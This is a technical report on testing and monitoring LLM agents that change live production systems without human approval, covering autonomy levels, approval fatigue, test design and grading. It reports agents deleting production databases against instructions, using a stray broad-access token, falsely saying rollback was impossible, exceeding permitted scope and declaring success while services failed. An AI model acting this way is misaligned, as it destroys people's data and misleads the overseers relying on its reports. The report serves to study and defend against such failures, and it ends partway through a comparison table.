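# Evaluation and Monitoring Requirements for AI Agents That Change Live Systems Without Human Approval

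## What changes when an operational agent runs without approval

An operational agent is software that uses a large language model to manage live computer systems. It restarts services, rolls back faulty releases, edits database records and changes cloud infrastructure. In the cautious arrangement, the agent investigates a fault and proposes a repair, and a person approves the repair before the agent carries it out. Some organisations no longer require approval for part of their work. A mistaken repair then reaches the live system directly, so the organisation needs another reason to trust the agent, both before it starts running without approval and for as long as it does.

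### How such an agent works

A run begins with a trigger, usually an alert from monitoring software. The model receives the alert and a list of tools it may use. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model proposes a shell command, a file edit or a call to another program's interface (an API), and the surrounding software executes it and returns the result. The loop repeats until the turn is complete. The software handles a command that deletes a database the same way as one that lists databases. Whether the deletion succeeds depends largely on the agent's credentials, meaning the passwords, keys or tokens it can present.

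A mutation is any action that changes the state of a live system, such as a write, a deletion, a restart or a permission change. Its blast radius is how much of the system, and how many users, one wrong action can affect. Restarting one server in fifty has a small blast radius, while deleting the database behind all fifty has a very large one. Rollback means returning a system to an acceptable earlier state after a change. The trace is the ordered record of one run, including its inputs, tool calls, results, changes and software versions.

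A well-built run ends with a check that the repair worked. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes this process in AI Operator, Google's agent for site reliability engineering (SRE), Google's name for keeping large services running. AI Operator takes in an alert, runs several investigations in parallel and selects a repair. It then waits for a set period and checks whether the alert has cleared. If the alert persists, the agent investigates again. If it cannot find the cause, or the case falls outside its safe boundaries, it stops and escalates the case to a person, along with its investigation history.

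### Where approval sits in Google's autonomy levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues grade autonomy from L0 to L4 by who performs each of five functions. Their definitions show that the third column of their table refers to approval, although its heading is "Mitigate".

| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve | Carry out | Direct a multi-step resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Software | Person | Person | Person | Person |
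| L1, assisted | Software | Software | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Software | Software | Person | Software | Person |
| L3, high | Software | Software | Software | Software | Person |
| L4, full | Software | Software | Software | Software | Software |

L2 and L3 differ only in who approves the repair plan. At L2 the software monitors, investigates and carries out the repair, but a person must explicitly approve the plan first. At L3 the software approves its own plan in specific, well-defined scenarios, and often only notifies people. People still handle novel situations that need several improvised steps.

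An agent's skill and access need not change when it starts running without approval. It may issue the same commands with the same credentials as the day before, but nobody intercepts the bad ones. Outcome figures from L2 overstate how well the agent performs on its own, because they leave out every plan that a reviewer rejected. The relevant record is everything the agent proposed, including those rejected plans.

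A single agent can also operate at two levels. AI Operator works at L2 for critical operations and at L3 for minor incidents. It therefore makes more sense to assign a level to a workflow than to the whole agent. A workflow is a bounded job with a trigger, a set of permitted actions and a defined end state. An unsupervised run is one execution of a workflow in which no person approves any action before it takes effect. Google promotes agents one scenario at a time, based on sustained success on past cases that human experts have verified.

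### Three deletions

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), he had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent not to change code without permission. The agent still deleted the live production database. Fortune (2025) reported that the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When asked why it deleted the database, the agent wrote that it had panicked at empty query results, but this is weak evidence of the cause because a model can generate a plausible explanation that is false.

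The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually, but The Register quoted a post of 19 July in which he wrote that "the rollback did work". The post is first-hand and more specific than Fortune's account. The technology site The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes. Replit's chief executive later announced automatic separation of development and production databases.

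The second case is better documented because the engineer responsible, Alexey Grigorev (writing as alexeyondata), described it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. In February 2026, he was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a small website to Amazon's cloud, AWS. The job used Terraform, which creates and destroys cloud infrastructure and keeps a "state file" listing what it manages. Against the agent's advice, Grigorev put the new site into the same Terraform setup as DataTalks.Club, a live course platform, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

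The state file was on an old laptop. Without it, Terraform treated the existing infrastructure as missing and began to build duplicates. Grigorev stopped that and asked the agent to delete only the duplicates, then pointed it to an archive from the old laptop for comparison. The agent unpacked the archive, which replaced the current state file with an older one that listed the whole course platform. When it had problems deleting the duplicates one by one, the agent said it would run `terraform destroy` because this would be cleaner. The command removed the production database, its network, its load balancers and the automated snapshots. AWS support found a snapshot that Grigorev's console did not show, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. Fortune (2026) reported the same sequence in less detail.

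On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. Founder Jeremy Crane dated the deletion to "yesterday afternoon" in his post of 25 April, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and its routine task concerned only the staging environment, a test copy of the live system. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reported for ABC News that the agent met a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. The volume held the production database and its backups, and deleting it took about nine seconds.

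Railway's own explanation, in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, is that the agent found a token on the developer's machine that gave access to the entire account, and used it to call an old API route. Railway's dashboard held deletions for 48 hours so that users could undo them, but the API route deleted data immediately. Railway kept separate disaster backups offsite and, according to Crane, restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive learning of the problem. Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to the API (*Undoable volume deletes*, 2026).

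*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) finds that in all three incidents, instructions did not stop the agent, and a layer it could not reach saved the data. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager initiative, an honest mistake about blast radius, hostile instructions planted in something the agent reads, and a model pursuing a goal of its own. The first two explain the PocketOS incident quite well. The agent used a credential it happened to find, and it later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would stay inside staging. The DataTalks.Club incident looks like only a mistake about blast radius.

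These were coding agents with an owner in the session or close by, so they differ from a purpose-built operations agent on a fixed workflow, and three well-publicised accidents can't establish a failure rate. Ji and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They built 69 kinds of operational task from documented incidents and tool behaviour, then varied the wording of each instruction to change how clearly it stated the action, how uniquely it identified the target, and how far the consequences would spread. The agents ran with confirmation switched off. Across five combinations of agent and model, the agent touched a wrong object or exceeded the intended scope in between 55.8% and 67.8% of the runs in which it acted. Most of the instructions were deliberately vague, so those percentages should not be read as rates for ordinary work. More troubling for operations, the agents were barely less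 ready to act when the wording signalled a shared or production system.

### What approval contributes, and how volume wears it down

An approver judges the action separately from the model before it takes effect. The wait for approval also gives people time to object or to notice that the target's name contains "prod". Afterwards, a particular person is accountable for the decision.

All of this depends on the approver paying attention. Grigorev saw the message announcing `terraform destroy`, found the reasoning logical and let the command run. Such lapses become routine as approval requests multiply. Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and it used the term "approval fatigue" for people ceasing to look closely at what they approve. It later reported a figure of 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

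A high approval rate proves little by itself, because approving 97 of every 100 prompts is correct if those 97 are harmless. A better measure is how often people refuse dangerous commands, which Anthropic tested on 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

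The testers had none of their own code at stake, so they may have been less careful than an engineer responsible for a live shop. The result also supports an Anthropic product, an automatic check that reviews actions in place of the user and that blocked 89% of the same commands. Neither point easily explains why testers refused less often as they saw more prompts. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. Some of the plan rejections will be matters of taste, but the gap suggests that users give more thought to approving a whole plan once than to approving its steps in a dozen separate prompts.

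If the approver at L2 was approving actions without reviewing them, moving to L3 may remove less protection than it appears to. Approval still has value. In an earlier test on 52 real overeager actions, Anthropic's automatic check let 17% through, and the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Software can replace some of what an approver does. An automatic check provides a second judgement, though it has its own blind spots, and Railway's 48-hour hold restores the delay without requiring anyone to be available. Accountability is harder to transfer to software. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require a distinct identity for every agent and a permanent record of its actions, which establishes which agent acted. Somebody must still answer for the decision to let it act, and without an approver that can only be whoever authorised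 the workflow.

### A checkout workflow

An online shop with many regional storefronts and frequent releases might have 400 bad releases a month, or about 13 a day, that make the checkout fail. Each time, an alert triggers an agent, which diagnoses the fault and rolls back the release. The agent then resizes the database connection pool, the limited set of connections between the checkout and its database, because failing requests can use them all up. Finally, it clears duplicate entries from the order queue, where retried purchases may appear twice, and verifies that the checkout has recovered.

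| Permitted action | Mutation? | Hard to undo? |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs, metrics and release history to diagnose the fault | No | Nothing to undo |
| Roll back the checkout release to the previous version | Yes | Sometimes |
| Resize the checkout's database connection pool | Yes | No: restore the old number |
| Delete duplicate entries from the order queue | Yes | **Yes**, unless the agent saved a copy first |
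| Read error rates and queue contents to verify recovery | No | Nothing to undo |
| Escalate to the engineer on call | No | Nothing to undo |

The release rollback is often safe, since the shop can deploy the newer version again. But Papapanagiotou and colleagues warn that when many changes ship in quick succession, going back to an old version can also remove bug fixes and security patches made in between. Queue deletion is the worst item on the list because two entries that look identical may be two real purchases, and the shop might learn of the mistake only when a customer complains.

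The agent's operating envelope is the set of tasks, targets, permissions and conditions for which the shop claims the agent is reliable. Anything not in the table, such as editing customer records, changing permissions or acting on another service, is outside that envelope.

If a person had to approve each mutation, a run that uses all three would need three approvals. A month of such runs would need 1,200, or about 40 a day. That is close to the volume at which Anthropic's testers had nearly stopped refusing anything, although a shop would spread the work over a longer day and probably over several people. Approving one plan per run would cut the monthly total to 400.

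Without human approval, the shop has to manage the workflow by its measured results. The following terms come from two chapters in Google's books on site reliability engineering, *Service Level Objectives* and *Implementing SLOs*. A service-level indicator (SLI) is a measured quantity, here the share of runs that end with a working checkout. A service-level objective (SLO) is the target for that indicator over a stated period, such as 99% in a month. The error budget is the number of failures the objective allows, which for 400 runs is 1%, or four.

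That indicator would miss the queue mistake, because a run that restores the checkout counts as a success even if it also deletes thirty genuine orders. The shop therefore also needs to track the harmful-change rate, which is the share of runs that leave damage or a change outside the permitted scope, whether or not they completed the task. At 400 runs a month, a harmful-change rate of one in 200 means two such runs a month.

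## Choosing what to test: tasks, targets and starting conditions

Test results support a reliability claim only for conditions like those in the tests. Suppose the checkout agent completes fifty clean rollbacks on one storefront, each after an alert that names the faulty release. The shop still knows little about how the agent would handle a vague alert on a storefront with an unusual configuration. The shop therefore has to choose its test conditions before it can learn much from a pass rate.

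### The coverage grid

An organization can make its choice of tests explicit with a grid that covers every action the agent is permitted to take. Each cell combines one action with a target, a starting state of the system, a permission level for the agent, a level of clarity in the instruction and a blast radius, meaning how much an error could affect.

Even a coarse grid for the checkout has three mutations, three kinds of storefront (large, small and oddly configured), five starting states, two permission levels, three styles of alert and two sizes of blast radius. That makes 3 × 3 × 5 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 540 cells. Running each cell ten times would take 5,400 runs, more than the 4,800 incidents the workflow handles in a year. Here are eight of the cells, with the response the shop would want in each.

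| Action at stake | Storefront | Starting state | Agent can change | Alert names | Blast radius | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll back release | Large | Bad release | This storefront | Storefront and release | One storefront | Roll back |
| Roll back release | Large | Older version lacks a security fix | This storefront | Storefront and release | One storefront | Escalate |
| Roll back release | Small | Release is sound, payment provider is down | This storefront | Storefront only | One storefront | Change nothing, escalate |
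| Resize pool | Oddly configured | Bad release | All storefronts | Storefront only | Several that share the pool | Escalate |
| Resize pool | Small | Fault has already cleared | This storefront | Neither | One storefront | Do nothing |
| Delete duplicates | Large | Bad release | This storefront | Storefront and release | One storefront | Save a copy, then delete |
| Delete duplicates | Large | Genuine orders that look identical | This storefront | Storefront and release | One storefront | Keep the orders, escalate |
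| Delete duplicates | Small | Bad release | All storefronts | Neither | Several | Touch only the affected queue |

The permission column is easy to neglect. In the PocketOS incident, the agent used a token that gave it access to the whole hosting account. If the shop tests with narrow credentials and then deploys with broad ones, its tests can't show whether the agent will access another storefront's queue.

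Benchmark builders have the same problem with size. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a set of live test environments for operations agents, provides 47 kinds of fault and 139 services to inject them into. There are 3,623 compatible pairs of fault and service, not counting tests that combine faults. The validated set contains 90 problems.

### What ambiguity does to an agent

UnderSpecBench, the benchmark Ji and colleagues used to test vague instructions, comes close to a filled-in grid. Its 69 task families range from closing old issues and deleting stale branches to restarting deployments and changing log retention. Within a family, the environment and the correct action stay fixed, and only the wording of the instruction changes, along three axes:

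- **Intent clarity** has four levels, from a fully specified action to one with the context stripped out.
- **Target certainty** also has four levels, from a complete and unique name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius** has two levels, a contained development system and a shared or production one.

That gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings per family and 2,208 prompts in all. Ji and colleagues ran them on five configurations, each pairing a model with a harness, the software that runs the model's commands.

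The paper's abstract gives 55.8% to 67.8% as the share of all runs in which the agent crossed a boundary, but its findings give the same range as a share of only the runs in which the agent acted. The results table shows that the second is correct. For example, Claude Code with Haiku 4.5 acted safely in 21.4% of all runs and overstepped in 27.0%, so it acted in 48.4%, and 27.0 divided by 48.4 is 55.8%.

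| Harness and model | Safe success, all runs | Overstepped, all runs | Overstepped, runs with an action | Asked a question, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Haiku 4.5 | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 36.8% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Haiku 4.5 | 21.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |

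Over all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%, which is the range to compare with a harmful-change rate because both count every run. Agents can rank differently in the two columns. DeepSeek-v4 is among the best on only the runs in which it acted, but it did the most damage overall because it acted in 83% of runs and almost never asked.

Target certainty mattered most. When the agents acted, the share of runs that succeeded safely fell from 67.9% when the instruction named a unique target to 8.6% when the target was vaguest. Unclear intent lowered that share less, from 50.9% to 29.4%. Blast radius made almost no difference. The agents acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% of runs on shared ones, with about equal accuracy. The shop should therefore test several degrees of target ambiguity. It can't assume that an agent will be more cautious when more storefronts are at stake,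 so the cells with a large blast radius need their own tests.

How often agents exceeded the permitted scope also varied with the kind of system. They did so in 59.8% of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77.2% on infrastructure and capacity, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% on the other seven kinds. The shop's release rollbacks and connection pools belong to the two groups with the highest rates.

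These rates probably overstate the danger for a current agent. Most of the prompts are vague by design, Haiku and Codex-mini are small models, and each task has only one action scored as safe, so a defensible alternative can count as a violation. The infrastructure figure also comes from only a few task families. The tests don't vary the permission level, since the agent always acts for the same authorised user. The comparison between harnesses is still useful. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, so the shop needs to test the model in the software it will deploy.

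### Consequence first, then frequency

With 540 cells and a limited budget, the shop should first consider the worst plausible result in each cell. Losing genuine orders is permanent and harms customers, so the shop should test every cell in which the agent could delete one, however rare the cell is. It should do the same for cells in which a rollback could reopen a security hole. A badly sized pool may only slow the checkout until somebody restores the old size, so the milder pool cells can wait. The shop should spend the remaining budget on the most common conditions.

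Frequency alone would be a poor guide to what to test. Suppose one incident in 200, or two a month, involves genuine orders that look identical. A random sample of 100 past incidents would have a 61% chance of containing none (0.995 to the power of 100). Multiplying each cell's likelihood by its cost would also be unreliable, because the shop's estimates are worst for the rare events that would dominate the sum.

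Frequency is the right basis for choosing faults in the second stage. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that runs agents continuously for 90 minutes, samples from its own catalogue of 700 faults in the proportions that an earlier study found at a large cloud service. Code bugs make up 27.0% of that mix, failed dependencies 16.4% and authentication faults 4.6%. An organisation can take its own proportions from its incident log.

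A test set weighted towards dangerous cells doesn't directly give the live success rate. If the agent passes 99% of ordinary cases and 80% of those with look-alike orders, its success rate on a set with equal numbers of each is 89.5%. Weighting the results by how often each kind of case occurs in live use gives 98.9%, but this figure doesn't show that the agent fails one in five of the cases where failure loses orders. The shop should report the two groups separately.

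### From a past incident to a test case

Barton's *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents* describes how the monitoring company Datadog makes test cases for Bits Investigation, its incident-investigation agent. Each case pairs the true cause of an incident, which the agent never sees, with a snapshot of the evidence available at the time. Logs and metrics expire, so a team that doesn't capture them soon after an incident can't make a test case from it later.

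Datadog's first snapshots held only the signals connected to the cause, and the agent did better on them than in real investigations. The team then widened each snapshot to include unrelated components that had similar names or came from the same platform or team. The pass rate fell by roughly 11%. The team also had to discard many of the early cases, which reduced the number of usable ones by 35%. A company that saves only the logs of the faulty release would make the same mistake.

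The true cause recorded for each test also needs care. Bits proposes it from customer feedback and its own investigation, and people review proposals with low confidence scores. This cut validation time by more than 95%, but when an agent helps set the correct answers for its own tests, the tests can miss the same things the agent misses. Datadog compared the results with human judgement and was satisfied, although this is a vendor's account of its own product.

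Recorded evidence is enough to test diagnosis. *Cloud-OpsBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) contains 754 recorded cases, made by breaking two demonstration applications and storing the answers to every supported query, on average 599 per case for the smaller application and 1,708 for the larger. But a recording can't show how the system would respond to a rollback. To test its three mutations, the shop needs a working copy of the checkout that it can return to the state just before the repair, with the same release, pool size and queue contents. It can then grade a run by comparing the copy's state before and after.

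### Google's evaluation pipeline

Google bases its promotion decisions on expert-verified cases that it calls "golden data". Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that, to produce these cases, a system called IRM-Analyzer first reconstructs what people did during an incident. It turns chat messages, incident notes and command lines into a timeline of actions, tools and the hypotheses that responders considered.

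The next step is to label the correct response. Google grades these labels by quality as gold, silver or bronze. Human experts verify gold labels. Software produces silver labels, and Google calibrates their confidence against gold labels and sets a minimum standard. Automatic rules produce bronze labels.

The grades matter because a wrong label can make a wrong action look right. Suppose the checkout agent proposes a rollback in 200 incidents and the bronze labels agree with 190 of them, an apparent precision of 95%. Engineers then check 50 of the agreements and find five in which both the label and the proposal were wrong. If the same 10% error rate holds across all 190 agreements, about 171 proposals were right, and the true precision is about 86%.

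Experts can't check every incident, so Google uses stratified sampling, which divides incidents into groups and picks some from each for manual review. This keeps rare kinds of incident in the gold set. The shop could group its incidents by storefront, by type of release and by whether the queue held identical entries.

Google collects gold labels from on-call engineers when they declare an incident mitigated. The system suggests which repairs fixed the incident, and the engineer accepts, edits or rejects the suggestions. This is efficient because it avoids a separate labeling task, but as with permission prompts, a tired engineer may accept a plausible suggestion without much thought. Any error then becomes part of the standard for every later test. Having a second reviewer check a small sample would help estimate how often this happens.

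Google tests the agent every night on a rolling set of recent incidents and uses the results to decide whether to release a new version. A rolling set reflects changes in the systems that an annual test would miss. At 13 incidents a day, the shop could add about 90 cases a week if its engineers verified them all. Datadog runs its full set weekly and smaller subsets in between. Barton reports that one new reasoning strategy did very well on a small subset, but the full run exposed a regression.

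### Cases where the right response is to change nothing

If every test contains a fault that the agent can repair, an agent that always makes a change can score well. The test set therefore also needs control cases with no fault, such as an alert from a brief traffic dip that has already ended. It also needs real faults that the agent should leave to a person, such as an outage at the payment provider.

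Clark and colleagues injected brief, harmless disturbances, two every five minutes, alongside a real fault. The rate of correct diagnoses fell for every combination of agent and model, by 2 to 11 percentage points. When the researchers read through the runs, they saw agents treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault, even when it was one of the harmless disturbances. In several cases, an agent found evidence of the real cause but disregarded it because it didn't fit the agent's diagnosis. A real fault was always present, so the experiment doesn't measure how often agents diagnose a fault in a healthy system. But it suggests that they could easily do so, which makes it important to test them on healthy systems too.

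An agent's intervention can also be worse than none. Tian and colleagues compared each agent with a run in which nobody intervened, using the same faults at the same times. In six of the 18 combinations of method and language model, users had more failed or slow requests with the agent than without it. The worst case had 50% more, but a couple of the six differed by only a few percent, which may be chance. The test conditions were also severe, with about six faults active at once, and the models were inexpensive. Still, the shop can easily make the same comparison by replaying a fault with the agent switched off, to see whether the agent's repairs help at all.

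An agent that escalates everything would pass all of these cases but be useless. The shop has to score these cases alongside ordinary repairs, and count needless escalations as well as needless changes.

### Incidents that have never happened before

Future incidents may differ from the past ones used for testing. *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2023) studied a year of incidents in a Microsoft email service and found that 163 of 653, or 25%, had a new category of root cause, though some of these categories may have occurred before that year. *Automated Root Causing of Cloud Incidents using In-Context Learning with GPT-4* (2024) scored how closely incidents resembled earlier ones and found that 10.7% were unlike anything in the history, while only 18.8% had a very close match. At the 10.7% rate, the shop would see about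 43 wholly unfamiliar incidents a month. The true number should be lower because the workflow handles only bad checkout releases, although every release contains new code.

Agents do much worse on unfamiliar kinds of failure. Clark and colleagues sorted their problems into three groups: 34 from older benchmarks, 43 that put similar faults into different applications or components, and 13 of new kinds, such as disk errors and overloads that sustain themselves after the trigger is gone. An agent succeeded if it both diagnosed and repaired the fault.

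| Agent and model | Older problems | Similar faults elsewhere | New kinds of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7% | 58.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 60.8% | 70.5% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 57.8% | 61.2% | 15.4% |

The new kinds of fault are also harder, so novelty doesn't explain the whole drop. Moving a familiar fault to a different place made little difference (middle column). The shop therefore has reason to spend more of its budget on testing different kinds of fault than on repeating the same fault on every storefront.

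One reply to the objection is to generate cases that haven't happened yet. Wang and colleagues used language models to turn documentation and known faults into 800 plans for breaking a system, tried each one on real machines, and rejected the 46 that didn't produce a stable, diagnosable fault. Tian and colleagues wrote plausible code changes with hidden defects that still passed the service's unit tests. These changes closely resemble a bad checkout release. The shop can also use other companies' incidents. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 public incident reports from five large cloud systems, including Atlassian, GitHub and Azure. All of these cases still come from failures that somebody has already experienced or imagined.

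A second response is to hold back whole systems or causes during development and use them only for testing. Wang and colleagues show why testing on one system isn't enough. The model GLM-5.1 correctly diagnosed 78% of cases on the smaller application and 53% on the larger. Giving three models examples of past successful investigations raised their average accuracy from 70% to 79% on the smaller application but lowered it from 58% to 56% on the larger.

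The shop should keep all incidents with the same cause on one side of the split. Chen and colleagues found that 93.8% of recurring incidents came back within 20 days, and one kind appeared 11 times in 15 days. A random split would put near-copies of the same incident on both sides, so the agent's developers would in effect have seen the test.

The last reply is to accept that no test set will be complete and rely on the agent to escalate anything outside its operating envelope. Google's AI Operator is supposed to work this way. Agents in UnderSpecBench often guessed when they should have asked, which is a reason for caution.

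Software outside the model can enforce part of the boundary. For example, it can block a rollback when no release went out in the past few hours, or a deletion that covers more than a handful of orders. The shop can test the rest with the causes it held back. It picks a kind of fault that is outside the envelope and that the developers never saw, runs the agent on it, and counts how often the agent escalates without changing anything.

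## Grading a run by the state it leaves behind

For each test case, the shop needs a rule for deciding whether the agent passed. The two signals that are easiest to collect are the alert and the agent's own report, but both can mislead. The checkout alert would clear after a correct rollback, but also if the agent emptied the order queue or blocked the failing traffic. Google's AI Operator ends a run by waiting and checking that the alert has cleared. That check is sensible during live work but too weak for grading an agent. A state-based check ignores the agent's report and compares the system before and after the run.

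Fu, Drabla and colleagues (2026), in *Incident-Arena*, tested what happens when an agent's report is false. They changed a database-repair task so that a process beyond the agent's reach restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had made a test write that happened to succeed just before the fault returned, so it was overconfident rather than dishonest. A grader that trusted the report would have passed all 11 runs, but they all failed when graded on measurements of the service.

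The same rule works for smaller jobs. In *Introducing o11y-bench*, the monitoring company Grafana Labs describes how it grades an agent that reports having fixed a dashboard. The grader opens the saved dashboard, runs its query and compares the result with that of a reference query.

### A grader for the checkout

The shop can build its grader in six steps, most of which follow Incident-Arena.

1. Measure the healthy system. The shop runs its copy of the checkout under quiet and peak traffic, and records the share of purchases that succeed, how long they take and the error rate. These figures set the limits for a pass. Fu and colleagues fix their limits before any agent runs, so nobody can adjust them to suit the results.
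2. Inject the fault. The shop deploys a bad release and lets a traffic generator retry failed purchases until duplicates build up in the queue. It also adds a few pairs of genuine orders that look identical. The generator keeps a private list of which entries are which.
3. Let the agent finish. The run ends when the agent declares that it is done or its time runs out. The test software then stops the agent's process, so that the agent can't prop up the service while the grader measures it.
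4. Keep the traffic running. New purchases continue for a fixed period, three minutes in Incident-Arena, while the grader repeats the measurements from the first step.
5. Restart the checkout. If the agent resized the connection pool only in the running process, the old size will come back. Where a recurring event set off the fault, the grader triggers that event again.
6. Check recovery, durability, data and scope. The run passes only if the service is within its limits, the repair survived the restart, every genuine order is still there and nothing outside the permitted list has changed.

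Suppose the queue held 40 duplicates and the agent deleted 43 entries, including all 40. The checkout works, the alert has cleared and the pool size survives the restart, but three customers have lost their orders. The run fails and counts towards the harmful-change rate. To detect the loss, the grader has to compare the queue with the generator's list. Comparing the queue before and after the run wouldn't reveal it, because new purchases have changed the queue too.

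It also helps to grade the choice of records separately from the change made to them. Ye and Hu (2026), in *From Outcomes to Components*, asked three models to repair corrupted rows in a database of about 600,000 transactions. They then kept the rows each model had selected but replaced its change with the exact reverse of the fault. In 17 of 108 repairs, this correct change made the data worse, and in all 17 the model had selected unaffected rows. For a deletion, the choice of rows is the only thing to grade. In the queue example, the agent found all the duplicates, but only 40 of the 43 entries it deleted (93%) were duplicates.

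Comparing end states misses changes that the agent reverses before the run ends. If the agent gives itself wider permissions for five minutes and then removes them, the final state looks normal, and only the trace can show the change.

### Checking the grader itself

Before grading any agent, the shop should run the test twice with a script in the agent's place. In the first run, the script applies a known correct fix, and the run must pass. If it fails, the limits are too tight or the copy of the checkout is broken, and the shop would blame agents for a problem with the test. In the second run, the script does nothing, and the run must fail. If it passes, the fault never took hold or cleared by itself, and agents would get credit for an unnecessary repair. In the healthy control cases, the run where the script does nothing must pass.

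Fu and colleagues repeat both checks in every experiment. On all 20 tasks, the scripted fix passed and doing nothing failed. They ran each script once per task, so they would usually miss a grading error that occurs one time in ten. The shop could add a third script that restores the service in an unacceptable way, such as by emptying the queue, and confirm that the grader rejects it.

### What Incident-Arena found

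Incident-Arena's 20 tasks run on three live applications: a team-chat system modelled on Slack (13 tasks), the Frappe business software (six) and the Saleor online shop (one). Fu and colleagues tested ten configurations of model and harness. They ran each configuration three times on every task at each of its reasoning settings, which control how much the model thinks before it acts, for a total of 3,000 trials of up to an hour each. A trial passed only if it cleared both an outcome gate, which covers success rates, latency and errors under fresh traffic, and a safety gate, which covers durability, data and scope.

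Agents passed 1,139 trials, or 38%. GPT-6 Astra did best, averaging 59.0% across its reasoning settings, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 54.0%. The best single configuration scored 64.3% according to the abstract, 65% according to the conclusion, and 60.0% according to a chart of the results. The chart's figure is 36 passes in 60 trials. The abstract's figure would fit 36 passes in 56, so it may exclude four trials. The tests predate Claude Fable 5.2, and the best current agents may do better.

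Fu and colleagues sorted the failures into classes. A failure can fit several classes, so they also checked the classes in a fixed order and assigned each failure to the first one it fit. Some figures in the last column are calculated from the shares they report for each model.

| What went wrong | Failures that fit | Counted once |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never declared that it had finished | 317 | 317 (16%) |
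| It changed a setting that the task did not permit | 448 | about 427 (22%) |
| It left the fault or its damage in place | 809 | 170 (9%) |
| Its repair did not last | 782 | about 517 (27%) |
| It declared success while the service was still unhealthy | 756 | 466 (24%) |
| Other | | about 51 (3%) |

These counts add up to 1,948 failures, but 1,139 passes in 3,000 trials would leave only 1,861. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusions. The second row matters most when deciding whether to remove human approval, because in those runs the agent changed something it shouldn't have. They make up about 15% of all trials, so the harmful-change rate on these deliberately hard tasks was at least that high. In 261 of them, the agent changed a different subsystem from the one with the fault.

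Configurations also failed in different ways. Between a quarter and a third of the two GPT-6 models' failures were runs that never finished, whereas a quarter of Claude Fable 5.1's failures were changes that were not on the permitted list. A pass rate counts both simply as failures, but an unfinished repair usually does less harm to the shop than a change to the wrong service.

The most informative result is that agents often failed even when they took the right actions. Of the 1,638 trials in which the agent carried out every action in the reference solution, only 966 (59%) passed. Another 340 failed only the outcome gate, sometimes because a backlog was still draining when the agent declared success, but more often because the agent never cleared damage left by the fault, such as duplicate records. In the checkout example, the agent would roll back the right release but leave the duplicates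 in the queue. Another 329 trials failed a safety check. In 145 of them, the agent had moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time, and in 38 it had fixed a connection pool and then raised it past its permitted maximum.

On the 12 tasks with more than one fault, agents issued only part of the fix in 595 trials. Only 15 of those trials passed, but agents declared the repair complete in 549 of the 595.

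Fu and colleagues conclude that agents mainly struggle to know when to stop. Trials with a full fix passed 72% of the time if the agent declared success within two minutes of its last correct action, but 19% if it took ten minutes or more. Differences in task difficulty don't explain this, because faster declarations also did better within 11 of the 12 tasks with enough data to compare. But an agent that still sees errors has a reason to keep working, so the delay may be a result of a failing repair rather than its cause. The shop would therefore do better to require a check under live traffic before the agent may declare success, and to block further changes once that check passes, than to tell the agent to finish quickly.

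More reasoning raised the pass rate only a little. Across the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate was 39.2% at the lowest setting and 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost of a trial rose from $1.46 to $3.38. The 95% interval for the gain in pass rate runs from −4.8 to +13.8 points, so the gain may be zero.

### What other benchmarks check

Operations benchmarks differ considerably in what they accept as a repair. IBM's ITBench, like SREGym, tests agents on live applications. *DBA-Bench* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses 106 database problems, and *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 infrastructure tasks that range from restoring power to a server to rebuilding a storage cluster. The last two columns follow the comparison by Fu and colleagues, who worked from published descriptions, so "no" can mean that the source doesn't mention the check.

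| Benchmark | Accepts a repair when | Checks for damage or changes elsewhere | Checks again after a wait or restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITBench | The alert clears | No | No |
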